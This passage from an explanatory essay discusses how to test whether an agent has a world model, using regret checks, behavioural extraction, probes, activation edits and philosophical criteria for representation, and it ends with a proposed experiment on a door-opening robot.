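If the proofs are correct, no experiment can refute the theorems about competent agents. If the transition function recovered from a robot's choices fell far outside the error bound of Richens and colleagues, we could conclude only that the robot was not competent enough or that its environment violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

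Experiments can still test whether a particular agent meets the competence premise. They can also help show whether the proved conclusions match what people mean by a world model, and provide evidence for or against the conjecture that competent agents have a separable model component.

### Checking the competence premise

To measure an agent's regret, researchers need to know the best achievable success, which depends on the true dynamics. They can measure regret in a game or simulator whose rules they know, but rarely for a robot working in a real building.

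The researcher gives the robot the eleven bets on ten attempts at the door, records its first moves and looks up the chances of winning. Larger environments need many more goals. The environment in the extraction experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, and therefore 2,000 possible transitions, so eleven bets on each would make 22,000 goals. Because Nayebi's theorem requires only low average regret, a researcher using it can test a random sample of these goals.

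An agent that fails this check may still have a good model, as the agents in the extraction experiment did, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. Nayebi points out that the theorems also don't imply that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If no goal depends on the hall light, a robot that ignores the light is not evidence against the theorems.

### Evidence for each reading

| Reading | What supports it | What counts against it | What is irrelevant |
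|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-encoded model | The probabilities recovered from the agent's choices match the true ones. | The recovered probabilities are wrong. | Probe scores and edits to activations |
| History-distinguishing memory | The agent chooses differently after two histories that end in the same observation. | It makes the same choice after both, although they call for different ones. | A failed linear probe, or a difference in activations that affects no choice |
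| Separable model component | One edit to a small part of the network changes many kinds of decision, as a real change in the door would. | Each kind of decision needs its own edit, or one operation does both the modelling and the planning. | Good performance, or a model recovered from choices |

For a policy-encoded model, the researcher has to compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones, because some model will fit almost any behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to attribute a specific world model and set of preferences even to an agent that acts at random. A single match can also be luck, so the researcher should repeat the test with other doors. A robot that always switches its bets at k = 7 will seem well informed about a door that opens 70% of the time, even though its bets don't depend on the door.

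Behaviour alone can be enough to show that an agent has memory. If a deterministic robot in the dark hallway answers the same bet differently after two histories with the same last observation, its internal state must have differed, since nothing else could have caused the different answers. A probe can then help find where the difference is.

The separable component is the hardest prediction to test because it is a claim about a boundary. In Wentworth's account, the component exchanges information with the rest of the network only through an interface. A researcher who thinks they have found the component could hold the activations at its interface at their ordinary values and disturb everything inside. If the boundary is real, the robot's choices should stay the same. Decoding the door's state from the supposed component is much weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues observe,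 activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that the network never uses again.

The conjecture is about what is likely, so a single exception, such as the Sokoban agent that uses the same weights for modelling and planning, would not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be a varied collection of efficient agents, competent at many goals, most of which had no such component.

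### What philosophers require of a representation

Whether the proved conclusions describe a world model is partly a matter of definition. Philosophers have proposed definitions of representation that researchers can test. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
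- **Use:** the network uses that information for its task. To test this, the researcher removes the information, leaves other properties as they were, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this, the researcher finds a case where they seem to be wrong, corrects them, and checks that the output improves.

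The phrase "in the expected way" excludes edits that merely damage the model's output. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had used the information. Harding also recommends checking each edit with several probes, because the network may not extract the information the same way any one probe does.

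The criterion of misrepresentation answers an old objection to equating representation with information. Suppose a robot's activations are the same when it faces an open door and when it faces a realistic painting of one. The activations are perfectly reliable evidence of "an open door or a painting of one", so the correlation gives no reason to say the robot is mistaken when it faces the painting. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that an account based on mutual information has to explain how a physical state can be wrong. The agent theorems have an advantage because the agent's goals supply a standard for error. A robot that bets as if the door opened 30% of the time, when the true rate is 70%, will lose bets it could have won.

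Not all philosophers include misrepresentation as a criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for beliefs, and treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and misrepresentation is not among them. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

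Yetman asks for robust behaviour, which need not be successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. The theorems are a way to infer a model from success, so they can miss an agent like this, but a probe followed by an intervention could find its map.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn sets a standard for understanding that explicitly excludes memorisation. A system understands a property of its environment if part of the system is an adequate model that tracks the property, stable links connect that model to the environment, and the system itself can derive predictions from the model. To detect memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a door, and checking that the predictions stay the same. The length of the system's description also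 shouldn't grow in proportion to the number of cases the system has seen.

By this standard, a policy-encoded model is not enough. The list of rules that wins all eleven bets is a set of memorised answers. The extraction algorithm can't make up for this because the observer runs it, so, like a probe, it is not part of the system's own ability to make predictions. Richens and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and explicitly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

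A memory that distinguishes histories comes closer. In a competent agent, it carries information that affects the agent's choices, which largely meets Harding's first two criteria. But a verbatim log of the history does the same without containing any prediction.

### When decodability is enough

Some questions don't require evidence that a system uses the information a probe decodes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which researchers speak of representation: as information, as information in a usable form, and as information that the system actually uses. It doesn't rank these, because each suits different purposes. To build a device that lets a paralysed person control a robotic arm, for example, engineers need brain activity from which they can decode the intended movement, whether or not that activity still moves any muscles.

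The same applies when the question is only what an agent could know. If an engineer can decode the values of possible moves from a language model that plays badly, training a better rule for choosing moves might improve its play without teaching it anything new about the board. A homeowner who worries that a robot's stored activations could reveal who was at home needs to know only what someone could decode. Some philosophical theories go further and equate representing with carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on such a theory, probes are directly relevant and language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

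But, as in the earlier example of the coded messages, the right probe depends on who is decoding. The homeowner should consider the most powerful probe an intruder could train. A researcher who wants to find out what the robot itself could use needs a probe no more powerful than the part of the network that would have to read the information.

### Why a failed probe settles little

Suppose a researcher probes the robot for the chance that a push will open the door, and the probe fails. Baker and colleagues point out that a decoding test examines two hypotheses at once, that the information is present and that it has a particular format. The probe may therefore fail because the information is present in a different format. They give the example of brain scans, which can miss information that is too localised or too brief to detect.

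The researcher may also have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time, since the robot might calculate the opening rate only in one middle layer, and only after it learns which bet it faces. Or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable. A robot that has only ever had to choose between the door and the corridor may record only which is better. Similarly, Othello probes did much better once researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The robot may also not be competent, in which case the theorems don't apply to it.

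Most of these explanations are testable. The researcher can measure regret first, and can try the same probe on a network with a built-in estimate of the opening rate. If it fails there too, the probe is the wrong tool. The researcher should also decide in advance which probes, layers and variables to try. Otherwise, after any failure, they can try another combination instead of counting the failure against the hypothesis.

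### How far a result should change our minds

A result is strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose we initially give a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the robot stores an estimate of the opening rate and that its bets depend on that estimate. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Result | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
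|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read whether the door is open | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% |
| An edit from 0.7 to 0.3 changes the bets as predicted | 0.60 | 0.01 | 98% |
| The same edit doesn't change them as predicted | 0.40 | 0.99 | 29% |

The calculation for the probe is

(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.52.

The probe's success does little to confirm the prediction, because the probe would probably have succeeded even if the prediction were false. The camera image may clearly show the door's position, and Li and colleagues note that when a network has many activations, some linear function of them is likely to pick out some simple fact the network never uses.

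The prediction about the edit is much riskier. Suppose the researcher uses the eleven bets on ten attempts and also the ten lotteries from Nayebi's method, offered as alternatives to a bet that the next push will work. The bets can switch at any of eleven places, and the robot can turn down any number of lotteries from zero to ten. If an edit set both the switching point and the number of refusals at random, both would be right about once in 121 tries, which is close to the 0.01 in the table.

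A failed edit lowers the probability only to 29%, because the 0.40 accounts for reasons the edit could fail even if the hypothesis is true, such as a second copy of the estimate elsewhere. A successful edit raises the probability so much only if the researcher didn't search for an edit that produced these particular choices. If such a search would succeed half the time even without a stored estimate, 0.50 replaces 0.01 and the probability rises only to 55%.

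### A proposed test for the door robot

The following experiment is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

Pushing opens a shut door 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the kind of building. The four kinds are equally common and look alike. Before it learns its goal, the robot pushes the shut door between 30 and 60 times for practice, which is usually enough to identify the kind of building. For example, if the door opens on 21 of 30 pushes, a rate of 70% is about 100 times as likely as a rate of 90%.

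To measure regret, the researcher gives the robot the eleven bets in each kind of building. If the robot bets badly, the theorems predict little or nothing about it, and the later steps can only be exploratory.

One test is to recover the rate from the robot's bets. A perfect robot switches its bet to "at most k" at k = 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the extraction algorithm returns 0.05, 0.25, 0.65 or 0.85, respectively. This tests only whether the robot has a policy-encoded model.

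The researcher trains a linear probe to decode the rate from the activations just after practice, with an untrained network and shuffled labels as controls. A second linear probe, the baseline, gets only the record of practice pushes. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to measure what activations add to a baseline like this. In its case study, some linguistic properties were accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested.

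This comparison works only if the number of practice pushes varies. If the number were fixed, a linear probe could calculate the rate from the record by adding up the openings. When it varies, no linear probe can calculate the rate exactly, because doubling both the openings and the failures doubles their contribution to the probe's score but doesn't change the rate.

**To edit the rate from 0.7 to 0.3**, the researcher calculates the average difference in activations between the two kinds of building, without looking at any bets, and adds it to the activations in a 70% building. The switch should move from k = 7 to k = 3, so exactly four of the eleven bets should change (k = 3, 4, 5 and 6). The robot should also prefer betting on the next push to three of the ten lotteries instead of seven, and it should choose the corridor that is clear 60% of the time over the door.

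These changes make the robot perform worse, since the door still opens 70% of the time. At k = 3, its chance of winning falls from 99% to 1%. As in the experiment by Liu and Chen, the researcher should compare the edit with no edit, a random edit of the same size and an edit meant for something else, such as another door. Probes for other facts, including whether the door is open, should give the same readings as before the edit.

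The researcher can also test whether correcting a mistaken estimate corrects the robot's bets. To create the mistake, the researcher jams the door during practice so that it opens only 30% of the time, then frees it. The robot should now bet as if the rate were still 30%. If its activations misrepresent the door in Harding's sense, changing the estimate in those activations to 70% should restore the winning bets.

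**Remove the rate.** Once the researcher erases the information about the rate, a robot that still knows the four kinds of building has to treat them as equally likely. For bets on ten attempts, it then switches at k = 5 in every building. Its performance on one-step goals shouldn't change, because pushing is the best way to open a shut door whatever the rate. For longer goals, its worst regret in a 70% building should grow:

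| Goal | Worst regret after removal |
|---|---|
| Have the door open at the next step | 0 |
| Bets on 4 attempts | 0.47 |
| Bets on 10 attempts | 0.82 |
| Bets on 20 attempts | 0.95 |

If the robot also becomes worse at one-step goals, the edit has probably damaged something else.

Three idealised robots that bet equally well would give different results in some of these tests. The first stores an estimate that its planner queries. The second has a table with an entry for every practice record and every bet in its training. The third is Flint's agent, which mixes modelling and planning and keeps only a record of its practice.

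| Test | Stored estimate | Lookup table | Flint's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the rate from the bets | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Offer a kind of bet that was not in training | Bets well | Has no entry for it | Bets well |
| Block access to the practice record just before the bet | Bets as before | Cannot find the right entry | Cannot score its candidate models |
| Change the rate to 0.3 without changing the record | All decisions about the door change together | Each bet needs a separate edit | The effect fades when the agent draws new candidates |

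Replacing the whole practice record with one from a 30% building would change the bets of both the table and Flint's agent as predicted, so this test can't distinguish them. The researcher has to edit only the supposed estimate and leave the record unchanged. Even if this works, the stored estimate may not be a separable component. To test that, the researcher would still need to disturb the inside of the component while holding its interface fixed.

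A trained network may match none of these robots exactly. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. In such a robot, the edit might change all the lottery choices but only two of the four bets, which would suggest that the estimate controls some decisions and simpler rules control the others. The researcher should report results for each kind of decision separately, because an average would hide this difference.
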